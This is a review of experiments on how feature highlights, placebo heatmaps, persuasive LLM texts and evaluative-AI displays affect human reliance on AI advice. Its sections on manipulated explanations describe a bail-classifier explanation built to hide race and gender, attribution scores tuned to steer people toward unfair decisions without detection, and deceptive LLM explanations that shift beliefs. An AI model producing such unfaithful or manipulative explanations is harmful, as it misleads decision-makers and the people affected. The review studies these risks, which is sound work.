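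Guo and colleagues then asked how much of the gain the ideal reasoner could achieve from the explanation alone. Similar past cases gave more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP scores did, but every type of explanation fell well short of the full 0.12. A physician would still have to get most of the benefit from the X-ray and the records. The calculation is an estimate, because the researchers had to group similar X-rays to keep the ideal reasoner from memorising individual patients. It measures how much information each explanation contains, and the researchers warn that the ranking may not match how well each one works with real people.

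### Which results each account explains

How easily people could check an answer accounts well for the difference between the maze and review results. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, people still had to do the reading needed to confirm the answer, and highlighted words brought no improvement over a confidence score. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, which Zhang and colleagues describe, explanations that made an answer easy to check reduced over-reliance on the AI when mazes were difficult.

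The biographies fit less well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that highlights helped on easy cases because people who know the answer can verify the AI. But someone who is sure that a biography describes a teacher can reject "surgeon" without a highlight, so she doesn't need one to check the prediction. The highlight may instead have led her to reread the text. Participants accepted some wrong predictions even on the easiest biographies, which they would mostly have got right alone. A highlight on an irrelevant word could have prompted them to use knowledge they already had. This is closer to Guo and colleagues' view that explanations help people use information they would otherwise neglect.

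People and an AI can also do better together than either does alone when the AI gives no explanation. Casolin and colleagues' participants went from 59.7% to 66.9% accuracy after seeing suggestions from an AI that was right 58% of the time. They could check the suggestions only by looking at the bird again. They presumably gained because they and the AI made different mistakes, and because they deferred to it more readily when they had been unsure. A confidence score can help in the same way, by showing when the AI is unsure. It gives people information about the recommendation's reliability that most could not work out from the features.

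Neither account predicts how persuasive a display will be. Participants in Spillner and colleagues' study switched more often after reading a text than after seeing coloured entries, although both formats described feature importance and neither could prove that a student would drop out. Fok and Weld's argument implies that people will struggle to use such explanations well, but not that one format will mislead them more than another. Guo and colleagues' framework can measure the harm after an experiment, but it relies on data about how people behaved and does not forecast their behaviour.

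The framework rules out one possible reason for the poor results, that the tasks left no room for improvement. When Spillner and colleagues tried to build an AI about as accurate as humans for their dropout task, simple models kept classifying more than 95% of students correctly, so the researchers had to weaken the AI on purpose. Their participants saw the students' records, the AI's advice and, in most groups, an explanation, yet reached only 72.3% accuracy. Most of the useful information was already on the screen, but the displays did not get people to use it.

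## Random, wrong and manipulated highlights

A loan officer might follow a recommendation more often when red and green bars accompany it, even if she learns nothing from them. The bars could persuade her because of the features they mark, or because having an explanation makes the software look competent. *In Search of Verifiability* cites experiments in which adding an explanation increased trust, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. Researchers separate the two effects by keeping the look of an explanation and replacing its content with content that is random, wrong or chosen to persuade people.

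### Coloured words chosen at random

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half of the 1,600 reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers invented the other half. The AI was a linear support vector machine, which adds up a weight for each word, and it classified 87% of the 320 test reviews correctly. Each group had about 80 workers, and each worker judged 20 reviews.

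The heatmap used shades of blue to highlight the ten words with the largest weights. It did not show whether a word pointed towards "genuine" or "deceptive", so it did not reveal the AI's answer.

| What workers saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Recommendation | 61.9% |
| Recommendation and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Recommendation and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Recommendation and a statement that the AI was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

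The last row matches the 74.6% that Bansal and colleagues list for fake hotel reviews. Those workers saw no heatmap, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of explanations.

Lai and Tan coloured the same number of words at random for another group of workers. This group followed the recommendation 73.4% of the time, compared with 78.7% for workers who saw the real heatmap. Both groups followed it significantly more often than workers who saw the recommendation alone.

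The published averages also reveal how often workers accepted wrong advice. As before, *q* is the AI's accuracy, and *r* and *w* are the shares of right and wrong recommendations that people accept. Overall, people follow a share *qr* + (1 − *q*)*w* of the recommendations. Subtracting the earlier formula for accuracy leaves

$$\text{share followed} - \text{accuracy} = (1-q)(2w-1)$$

With the real heatmap, the left side is 78.7 − 72.5, or 6.2 points. If *q* is 87%, workers accepted about 74% of the wrong recommendations and 79% of the right ones. Lai and Tan found no significant difference between the two rates in this group. They found one among workers who saw random colours, but that does not prove that the colours helped people judge the advice better.

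The same formula gives an upper limit on how often workers followed a recommendation shown alone. They accepted right recommendations at least as often as wrong ones, so an accuracy of 61.9% means they followed at most 66% overall. Random colours therefore raised reliance by at least 7 points and the real weights added another 5, so more than half of the heatmap's effect on reliance did not depend on which words it marked.

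Other uninformative details had a similar effect. Lai and Tan falsely told some workers that the AI was about 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing. These workers still followed the AI more often than those who had no information about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when the researchers added that the AI was "correct 5 out of 10 times".

The random heatmap controls well for the presence of colour, and the 5-point difference shows that content matters too, but not what kind of content. Random colouring often lands on words such as "the" or "of", which look like poor reasons for any answer. The real heatmap may have been more persuasive because its words were informative or only because they looked sensible. A third heatmap could distinguish between these explanations by marking words that look equally sensible but that the model gives little weight.

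Workers could learn something from the real weights. In one practice example, the heatmap coloured many occurrences of "my" in a fake review, and a participant then treated reviews full of "my" and "I" as deceptive. But workers who saw a heatmap without a recommendation did only slightly better than those who saw the review alone.

### A placebo for bar charts

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, called their random bars a "placebo explanation". Their 796 online participants compared two models that predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings. For each of ten listings, participants saw both models' predictions and errors, and bars for the most important features, and chose the model they expected to be more accurate on new listings.

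One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right answer. The bars came from SHAP, from the weights of a simple linear model (ridge or lasso regression), or from a random number generator. Half of the conditions used 19 numerical features, and the other half added eight more, most of them categorical.

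| Source of the bars | Right choices, 19 features | Right choices, 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Random bars contain no information about which model is better, yet people who saw them chose correctly 60.2% of the time in the larger dataset. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these participants chose the model with the smaller displayed error, although the instructions warned against relying on it. That rule gives the right answer for five of the ten listings in the smaller dataset and six in the larger one, close to the results in the first row.

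SHAP's 69.5% is about 9 points higher than the result with random bars, the placebo. Without the placebo, the improvement would look like almost 20 points, because the comparison would be with guessing. People who saw the ridge bars did 13.5 points worse than those who saw random ones, perhaps because the ridge bars distracted them from the displayed errors.

The comparison between SHAP and the simpler methods is less reliable, because each method explained a different pair of models. In the smaller dataset, the two ridge models had almost the same test score (0.448 and 0.440), so neither was much better than the other. The two models that SHAP explained scored 0.628 and 0.431. In the larger dataset, the gap was 0.14 between the ridge models and 0.36 between the models that SHAP explained. People may have done better with SHAP because its models were easier to tell apart. Each group also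 judged only ten listings, and Dinu and colleagues found that differences between listings mattered more than almost any feature of the display.

Dinu and colleagues asked participants to choose between two models, as a developer would, whereas a loan officer gets one recommendation and has to decide whether to accept it. The experiment therefore did not measure reliance. Because both models came with bars, it also could not show whether random bars made participants trust a model more or less.

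### Wrong about the case or wrong about the model

Random scores seldom amount to a claim that a reader could refute. Other experimenters have used plainly wrong explanations, but an explanation can be wrong in two ways. It can be false about the case, as when software output describes a bird's breast as red but the photograph shows a grey one. It can also be false about the model, as when a highlight marks the late payment although the model did not use it. The officer can discover the first kind of error by looking at the case, but she cannot see the second.

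*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews three experiments with deliberately incorrect explanations. Morrison and colleagues found that people classified birds less accurately when the explanations contradicted the pictures, and the drop was largest for non-experts. Spitzer and colleagues found that incorrect written explanations made human-AI teams worse at identifying architectural styles, and Cabitza and colleagues found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Baer and colleagues point out that people could often notice these errors. The losses might therefore come from a change in how much people trusted the AI rather than from misunderstanding how it worked.

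A wrong explanation can do harm even when the recommendation is right. An officer who spots the flaw may reject good advice. If she doesn't spot it, she may accept the advice and learn a false reason for it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier research in which most participants who saw a correct decision with a flawed explanation tried to reconcile the two rather than immediately doubting the decision. People were more likely to question the AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted.

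A poor explanation can be useful when the recommendation is wrong. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), participants judged a language model's answers, some of which came with highlights made by integrated gradients. Participants found these highlights less helpful than other explanations, and the researchers suggest that this made them more critical and slower to accept wrong answers. A more convincing explanation could have led them to accept more wrong answers.

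To test highlights that misrepresent what the model relied on, Baer and colleagues used a task in which prior knowledge couldn't help participants. The 200 participants looked at artificial graphs of a value over time and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each one A or B. A highlight marked the part of the graph that had supposedly decided the label. The researchers had built both the graphs and the AI, so they knew which part was decisive. They split participants into four groups, whose highlights overlapped with the decisive part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the labels of 20 more without feedback.

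People predicted the AI's answers less accurately with 70% or 55% overlap than with full overlap. Reducing the overlap from 70% to 55% made no further difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Less accurate highlights mainly reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than slightly lowering everyone's accuracy. Even with fully correct highlights, only some people did much better than chance.

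These results give designers some reason to doubt that every small gain in faithfulness helps readers, but the inconclusive comparison doesn't show that an 85% match is good enough. Asking users would not settle the question, because participants' ratings of their own understanding were related to their prediction performance only when the highlights were fully correct. Participants also did not decide any cases, and an officer who knows about lending might reject a faulty highlight or be misled by it in other ways.

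### False beliefs that outlast the advice

A false explanation can harm the current decision by leading someone to the wrong answer. It can also leave them with a false belief that affects later decisions made without the AI. An experiment that scores only AI-assisted decisions cannot detect this second harm.

Spitzer and colleagues did test for a lasting effect. According to Baer and colleagues, people who had worked with incorrect explanations were afterwards worse at identifying architectural styles on their own. This is stronger evidence of a lasting effect than a drop in accuracy while the explanation is on the screen, because participants could no longer defer to the AI. The explanations were written, however, and Baer and colleagues review no comparable test of deliberately wrong highlights. False bars could plausibly have similar lasting effects, since the investors in Bauer and colleagues'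 study kept the changed weights after the bars were gone, and the property experts applied their new beliefs to another city.

Lasting harm from a faulty highlight may be hardest to notice when the model's recommendation is right. Suppose the model recommends approving a loan applicant because of her stable job, but the highlight marks her postcode as the reason. The officer approves the loan and she repays it, which seems to confirm that the postcode was a good sign. The officer may then misjudge other applicants, but an audit of the decisions made with the software would find nothing wrong with this approval.

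*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations from large language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Deceptive explanations are designed to convince, so their effect may differ in strength from that of explanations that are wrong by accident.

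### An explanation that leaves out race and gender

Earlier sections considered a designer who selects true entries to serve another aim, such as the supplier who earns a fee for each approved loan. A designer can also misrepresent the model. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) examined this with experts in law and criminal justice, using a bail decision classifier that used race and gender.

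The researchers built the classifier from readable rules so that they could show it in full to some of the experts and find out whether they trusted it. Other experts saw a misleading explanation made of different rules, which omitted race and gender and used features that the experts considered proper, such as earlier time in jail and failure to appear in court. Experts were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation as when they saw the classifier itself. If that figure is a ratio of proportions, at most about 10% of the experts who saw the classifier itself trusted it.

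Checking how well an explanation predicts the model's answers, which researchers call its fidelity, would not necessarily expose the deception. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead, since it can match every answer while giving the wrong reasons. For example, suppose a lender's model refuses everyone from one district, and all the residents of that district, and nobody else, use the same bank branch. A rule about the branch would reproduce every refusal without mentioning the district.

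This study is indirect evidence about highlights, because its explanation summarised a whole model, whereas a highlight concerns one case, and its experts judged whether to trust the classifier instead of deciding on bail. Hiding a feature would probably have some effect with highlights too. People in Schoeffer and colleagues' study overruled the AI more often when the highlights marked gender, so they would probably have overruled it less often if the display had concealed gender.

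### Scores altered to move people

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested altered attributions on individual cases. They recorded how 272 people responded to recommendations with various feature scores and trained a small neural network to predict those responses. The network predicted 65% to 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task. Li and Yin then used it to find scores that should lead people towards a chosen answer without changing the AI's recommendation.

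They tested a harmful use of altered scores and a helpful one. In the harmful test, the scores steered people towards unfavourable decisions about one group and favourable decisions about another. In the income task, for example, the scores encouraged people to judge that men earned more than $50,000 and women did not. Comparison groups saw ordinary LIME or SHAP scores. 913 people took part in this test, and each judged 15 cases.

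Li and Yin measured unfairness by comparing two kinds of error between groups: false positives, such as predicting that someone will reoffend when they don't, and false negatives, such as predicting that someone won't reoffend when they do. In the helpful test, they compared accuracy.

| Task | AI and its accuracy | Harmful use | Helpful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Random forest, 76% | Larger gap in false positives | More accurate |
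| Reoffending within two years | Random forest, 62% | Larger gap in false positives | More accurate |
| Bias in a text | BERT, 79% | Larger gap in false negatives | More accurate |
| Toxic content in a text | BERT, 86% | Larger gap in false positives, but p < 0.1 only | No significant change |

The harmful scores made decisions significantly less fair in three of the four tasks, though on only one of the two measures in each. The analysis adjusted for participants' trust in the AI, which they reported after making their decisions. The explanations could have changed that trust, so adjusting for it may have distorted the estimates.

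For the helpful test, Li and Yin steered people towards an answer that combined the AI's prediction with people's unaided judgements. This combined answer was generally more accurate than either alone. They recruited another 276 people and compared them with the earlier groups who had seen LIME or SHAP. They did not randomly assign people to the two rounds of recruitment, so differences between the rounds could account for some of the improvement.

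The helpful scores resemble the fictional heatmap that Jacovi and Goldberg used to distinguish faithfulness from usefulness. Li and Yin did not derive the scores from the AI's computation, yet people who saw the scores made better decisions in three tasks. The benefit plausibly came from the combined answer, which the scores conveyed indirectly. Software could display that answer as a second recommendation, so people would know what was influencing them. Li and Yin did not compare the two approaches.

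### Whether people noticed

In both tests, Li and Yin found no significant differences between participants' ratings for the altered scores and for LIME and SHAP. Participants rated how useful, transparent, comprehensible and satisfying the explanations were, how well the explanations matched their own reasoning, and how much they trusted the AI. Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to detect anything abnormal.

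The ratings are good evidence that the altered scores raised no widespread alarm, but weaker evidence that nobody could have detected the changes. Each person saw only one type of explanation, so nobody could compare altered scores with real ones. Participants gave their opinions of the explanations, but the survey had no question about whether the scores looked tampered with. A person could also notice an odd bar and still rate the display as useful overall.

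Li and Yin required the altered scores to add up in favour of the AI's recommendation, so that the display would not contradict itself. This check is a poor test of whether the scores are faithful. Invented bars could easily pass it. The faithful bars in the loan file would fail unless the display included the baseline, because on balance they favour default and the recommendation is "will repay".

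### Written explanations with more or less persuasion

If highlights can persuade people even when their content is poor, text written to persuade might do so even more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested this with 320 online participants and explanations from GPT-4o, a large language model. Participants predicted whether an adult earned above an income threshold or whether a student would pass a class. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone, or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The researchers used only cases where GPT-4o made the same prediction with all three kinds of explanation, and its predictions were right about 70% of the time.

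The researchers had registered in advance that they expected more persuasive text to make people follow the AI more often, decide less accurately, and report confidence that matched their accuracy less closely. The results supported none of these expectations. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays (p = 0.44), and the researchers found no evidence that the texts substantially changed how well confidence matched accuracy. People followed the AI most often with the neutral text, the only one that raised reliance significantly above the level for predictions alone (p = 0.03). The extremely persuasive texts contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off.

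An exploratory analysis suggested why greater reliance did not improve accuracy. With all three kinds of text, people followed wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. They still followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, but the gap seemed to narrow. Participants learned the correct answer after every decision, so they had more chance to notice the AI's mistakes than a loan officer who waits years for a default.

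Persuasive text had other possible drawbacks. People took much longer to answer after reading the extremely persuasive version, even though timing began only once the whole text was on the screen. About 30% of participants outperformed the AI when they saw its prediction alone or with neutral text, compared with about 23% for the two persuasive versions, but this difference was not statistically significant.

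*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does not show that written explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, a statistically significant change. People overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant change. A direct comparison found no significant difference between the effects of explanations on right and wrong advice (p = 0.387), so the results do not establish that explanations helped only when the AI was right.

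### From prose to highlights

Across these experiments, a plain explanation can increase people's reliance on advice without improving their judgement of it. Lai and Tan's heatmaps had a similar effect, so it is reasonable to expect this pattern with highlights as well as prose. Designers don't need emotive language to create over-reliance, since a neutral paragraph or a few coloured words may be enough.

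Findings about the strength of persuasive language do not carry over so easily to feature attributions. A writer can make a sentence more emphatic without changing the facts in it, but lengthening a bar changes the reported importance of a feature to the model. Prose can also explain why a feature matters, for example that a late payment suggests money trouble. With a highlight, readers must supply that reason themselves, so its effect depends more on what they already believe. Participants in the GPT-4o experiment also had to wait for each text to appear word by word before they could answer, while an officer can ignore a bar chart.

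Written explanations and bar charts can also deceive in different ways. If a written explanation mentions three late payments and the file contains one, the officer can catch the error by checking the file. If a bar misstates how important a real late payment was to the model, she can't find the error in the file, and someone has to test the model to find it.

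## Showing evidence for and against each answer

Most of the displays described so far start from the AI's answer and give reasons for it. Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that software should start from the answers the person is considering. He imagines two friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, does the same for any alternative you raise, and leaves the choice to you. Miller wants decision support to work like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI, or hypothesis-driven support.

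### Why start from the person's options

Miller argues that people often ignore recommendations or follow them blindly, and that explanations have not helped much because many people don't engage with them. He blames the recommendation itself, because it takes control away from the decision-maker, who gets feedback only on the option the machine chose. He says it also interrupts experts, who narrow the options by intuition and then look for evidence about each one. Someone who sees a recommendation first may fixate on it and look only for evidence that supports it.

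In his view, explanations of the form "why A and not B?" don't solve this. They give reasons for A and against B, but none for B, even if the user suspects B is right.

Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it did best. This is a good argument for showing counter-evidence but a weaker one for hiding the recommendation, because a recommendation could serve as the early conclusion that the person then tests.

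Miller also asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, and only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster. A show of hands is weak evidence of what people want when they have work to finish. In experiments that Miller cites, participants liked cognitive forcing designs least, although these designs reduced over-reliance.

### What it could cost

Weighing several answers takes more effort than accepting one, and Miller concedes that evaluative AI is unlikely to reduce mental load. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. Miller also raises the harder problem that if people give little attention to recommendations and explanations, they may give no more to evidence. He replies that they will have more control and follow a process that comes naturally to them, but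 experiments need to test this prediction.

Showing evidence for and against each answer could also make the officer's decisions less accurate. If the AI is right more often than she is, then when she rejects an answer she would otherwise have accepted, she is more likely to introduce an error than to correct one.

Miller limits the proposal partly for these reasons. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. His description would fit a large business loan but probably not a queue of routine car loans.

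### The loan file on two screens

On a conventional screen, the officer sees the recommendation "will repay" and, below it, a green bar for the stable job. The screen omits the late payment because it doesn't support the recommendation.

On an evaluative screen, she sees two buttons, "will repay" and "will default", with neither selected. If she presses "will repay", the software lists the evidence on both sides, using the weights of evidence from the earlier example:

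| Will repay | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting point: 80% of applicants repay | +1.39 |
| For: stable job | +0.69 |
| Against: late payment | −1.39 |
| Total | +0.69, a 67% chance of repayment |

If she presses "will default", she sees the same figures with the signs reversed. With only two possible answers, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so the second list adds no information. At most, it may help by prompting her to consider default.

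Without the first row, she could make the mistake described earlier of forgetting the starting rate, and predict default. Miller suggests software could withhold the probabilities of the likely answers to avoid fixation, but in this file that would remove the figure she needs to avoid a wrong conclusion.

Le, Miller and colleagues, in *Towards the New XAI* (2024), turned the proposal into a method that works for any number of answers. The software takes each possible answer in turn and calculates the weight of evidence that each feature provides for it. The person can then adjust these weights before choosing:

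$$W(h) = \sum_i \gamma_i\, W(h : x_i)$$

Here *h* is an answer, *xᵢ* is a feature of the case, and γᵢ is the importance the person gives that feature. A dermatologist might set γᵢ to zero for dense hair on a skin image because she knows it is irrelevant, even if the model links it strongly to a diagnosis.

This adjustment is sound when the person has information that the model lacks. In the earlier case of the bank's error, the officer could set γ to zero for the late payment, which treats the payment record as unknown. But if the weights are accurate, she should not discount an entry just because it seems minor, since an entry that is weak evidence about the outcome already has a small weight.

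She still has to decide whether to lend. If a default costs five times as much as a repaid loan earns, as in the earlier example, she should refuse this applicant even though repayment is more likely. Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI does not help people judge how much each outcome matters.

### Two experiments on house prices

Le and colleagues tested the method on houses in Ames, Iowa. Participants saw six features of each house, such as its age and location, and divided 100 points between low, medium and high price according to how likely each seemed. The AI was a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent of one another. The first experiment had 302 online participants in three groups:

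- **Recommendation and explanation** (102 people) saw the AI's prediction and the weight of each feature for and against it.
- **Explanation alone** (99 people) saw the same weights without the prediction.
- **Hypothesis-driven** (101 people) saw the weights for all three price ranges, also without the prediction.

Everyone judged 12 houses. The researchers had chosen them so that the AI was right about six and wrong about six.

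| | Recommendation and explanation | Explanation alone | Hypothesis-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Time for the whole session | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The hypothesis-driven group had a significantly better Brier score than either of the others, and the groups took about the same time. People who saw only the explanation rated the task as harder than the others did, while the hypothesis-driven and recommendation groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Looking at three sets of evidence therefore did not measurably increase time or effort in this task.

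The Brier score here is the squared gap between someone's confidence in their chosen answer and the result, which counts as 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong. Anyone who put 50 points on one answer every time would score 0.25, better than all three averages, however well they judged houses. People could therefore score better by being less overconfident, without choosing the right answer more often.

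The reliance figures suggest that participants in the hypothesis-driven group also chose better. By the paper's formula, over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong predictions on which the participant was also wrong, and under-reliance is the share of its correct predictions on which the participant was wrong. On that definition, participants judged 61% of the houses correctly in the hypothesis-driven group, 54% in the recommendation group and 52% in the explanation group.

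The size of this advantage depends on how often the AI is right. The hypothesis-driven group was right 20.6 percentage points more often than the recommendation group when the AI was wrong, but 6.6 points less often when the AI was right. These differences cancel out if the AI is right about 76% of the time. With a more accurate AI, people would do better with the recommendation, provided they responded in the same way. Even the results most favourable to the proposal therefore support the objection that it loses some of the benefit of an accurate AI.

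Hiding the prediction lowered over-reliance by about 20 percentage points whether people saw one set of weights or three. Adding evidence for the other answers made no further difference to over-reliance but lowered under-reliance from 41% to 24%. Some of that improvement probably came from labelling, because people in the explanation group did not know which price range their bars referred to. A fourth group that saw the prediction and all three sets of weights would have shown whether counter-evidence helps when people know the AI's answer.

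### What people did with the evidence

In the second experiment, 95 new participants judged the same houses and explained each choice in writing. The researchers ran it separately because asking for reasons makes people think harder, which could have changed the first experiment's results. They classified 1,031 answers by whether the person had relied on the AI's evidence or on the features of the house.

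The hypothesis-driven group used the evidence most often for 10 of the 12 houses. People in this group also noticed when the evidence was inconclusive. One participant saw that low and medium had about the same amount of evidence for and against them, and chose medium because it seemed more balanced. People in the recommendation group tended to use the house's features to check the AI's answer, without realising that another answer was almost as well supported.

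For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, with strong evidence against a high one. Every participant who saw this display chose medium, but the price was actually high. Showing evidence for and against each answer cannot correct a model whose evidence is wrong. Hiding the recommendation offers little protection in such cases, because the answer with the most evidence in its favour is usually the one the model would have recommended.

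*From Evidence to Decision*, an expanded account of this work, extends the method to diagnosing skin cancer from images and reports promising results in both areas. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes the tool, which identifies visual features that a person can name and shows the evidence these features provide for and against each diagnosis. *Domain 2*, a supplement on the skin study, lists features such as irregular pigmentation and a whitish veil. A doctor using the tool has to judge both whether the software has correctly identified a veil and what a veil means.

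### An independent test with incomes

Miller co-authored the house-price study. Kornowicz (2024), a researcher outside his group, reached a less favourable result in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 facts about each individual, such as age and whether they had a degree. The AI was a logistic regression model, and the evidence was its SHAP values, divided into points for and against and shown as bars and text. In the evaluative AI group, participants had to press a button to see each side.

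| Group | People | Brier score | Seconds per case | Workload (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 | 0.26 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 | 0.28 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 | 0.29 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 | 0.27 |
| Evaluative AI | 91 | 0.230 | 52 | 0.28 |

The Brier scores did not differ significantly across the five groups (p = 0.154), and neither did workload, which participants rated on the standard NASA-TLX questionnaire. Every group with access to evidence was significantly slower than the groups without it.

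The accuracy result doesn't prove that the displays worked equally well. The evaluative AI group had the worst average, about three standard errors behind the group that saw only a recommendation, judging by the published averages and their spread. This gap is only a reason for concern, because the two groups were singled out after the fact as the extremes and each person judged only four cases.

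Part of the problem may have been that people had to press buttons to see the evidence, and only 57 of the 91 did so in every round. When people described how they had decided, those without AI named 3.1 facts on average, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative AI group. Kornowicz suggests that people with AI had left some of the thinking to it. They may also have named fewer facts because they had the AI to write about as well.

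The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Le and colleagues showed the evidence to everyone, so their hypothesis-driven group is closer to Kornowicz's evidence-only group than to his group with buttons. The evidence-only group did slightly better on average than the group that saw a recommendation with evidence (0.185 against 0.201). Le and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, though Kornowicz's may be due to chance. Kornowicz's AI was also right in 15 of the 20 cases he sampled from, or 75%. Based on the house-price results, we would expect almost no difference between the displays at that accuracy.

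### Evidence for the top two answers

A less radical design keeps the AI's recommendation and adds the evidence for the closest alternative answer. This addresses one-sided selection, in which the reader sees only the features that favour the AI's answer. For example, Bansal and colleagues used two colours to highlight the evidence for each answer, which made people less ready to accept the AI's answer than one-sided highlights did.

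With more than two possible answers, designers have to be careful about which answers each weight compares. Suppose the lender distinguishes borrowers who repay late from those who repay on time. A past late payment appears in the files of 5% of those who repay on time, 25% of those who repay late and 40% of those who default.

| Outcome | Chance before | Weight of the late payment | Chance after |
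|---|---|---|---|
| Repays on time | 60% | −1.87 | 19% |
| Repays late | 20% | +0.60 | 31% |
| Defaults | 20% | +1.39 | 50% |

The late payment is evidence for both late repayment and default, because each weight compares one outcome with all the others combined. An officer who has narrowed the choice to these two would see a supporting bar under each. But a direct comparison shows that the late payment favours default over late repayment by log(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. Miller allows for such comparisons between any two options, and they are the better display once only two are left.

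Adding up weights also becomes unreliable when pieces of evidence overlap or undermine each other. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with no experiment, proposes basing such systems on computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents reasons as arguments which can support or attack one another. A bank error, for instance, would attack the argument from the late payment instead of appearing as a separate point in the applicant's favour.

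### Highlights without a recommendation

Hiding the recommendation is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Over-reliance fell sharply in the house-price task, which suggests that hiding the recommendation can prevent anchoring, but under-reliance rose, which shows that people also miss good advice.

Other results are mixed. Kornowicz describes two experiments. In one, by Gajos and Mamykina, people made better decisions and learned more when given an explanation without a recommendation. In the other, by Carton and colleagues, the AI was less accurate than its users, and neither explanations nor recommendations helped. Le and colleagues suggest that the link between the features and the answer was easier to see in Gajos and Mamykina's task than in their own. In the loan file, the link is easy to see if red always means default. But an officer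 who can read the colours can also add up the bars, as Bin Rawshan and colleagues' participants did, and work out the hidden recommendation.

People may need the AI's recommendation less when the evidence itself gives them information. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people a language model's verdicts on factual claims, along with the documents behind each verdict. Participants rated the documents as the most useful source whether the AI was right or wrong, and used them less when they also had a written explanation. In pilot sessions, people who had to judge the claims themselves often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers instead asked participants whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. These results don't show that highlights would be equally useful, because a highlight usually points to something already on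 the page, rather than adding new information as a document can.

### A required first judgement

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see any AI output also guards against anchoring, and unlike the previous design, it lets them see the recommendation afterwards. Miller objects that this only delays Bluster's approach, because the software still offers no help with any option except the one it recommends.

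The most recent evidence comes from dermatology, where a team including Daneshjou and Ghassemi (2025) tested AI explanations on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, which reports the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, people relied on the AI more if they saw explanations before forming their own view. The findings suggest that software could require users to form a hypothesis first. Clinicians did best with the prediction alone, much as the recommendation-only group had the best average in Kornowicz's experiment. Neither result supports replacing recommendations with evidence for people who can already judge the case.

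A first judgement does not prevent double counting and may make it more likely. The officer weighs both entries before committing to an answer, so she may count them twice if the software then shows them to her again.

To avoid this, the software would need a record of what she has already taken into account. It could have her enter how much weight she gave each entry, then mark only those she missed or weighted very differently from the model. None of the experiments above tested such a display.

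## How to test whether highlights improve joint decisions

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that researchers often wrongly treat relying on an AI as the same thing as deciding well. The same mistake can arise when a bank adds highlights to its loan software. The bank can easily count how often its officers accept recommendations before and after the change, and if acceptance rises, the supplier may offer this as proof that the highlights work. An invented example shows how reliance and decision quality can diverge.

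Suppose the AI makes 100 recommendations on yes-or-no questions, and 80 of them are right.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Agreement with the AI | 80% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 37.5 points | 15 points |

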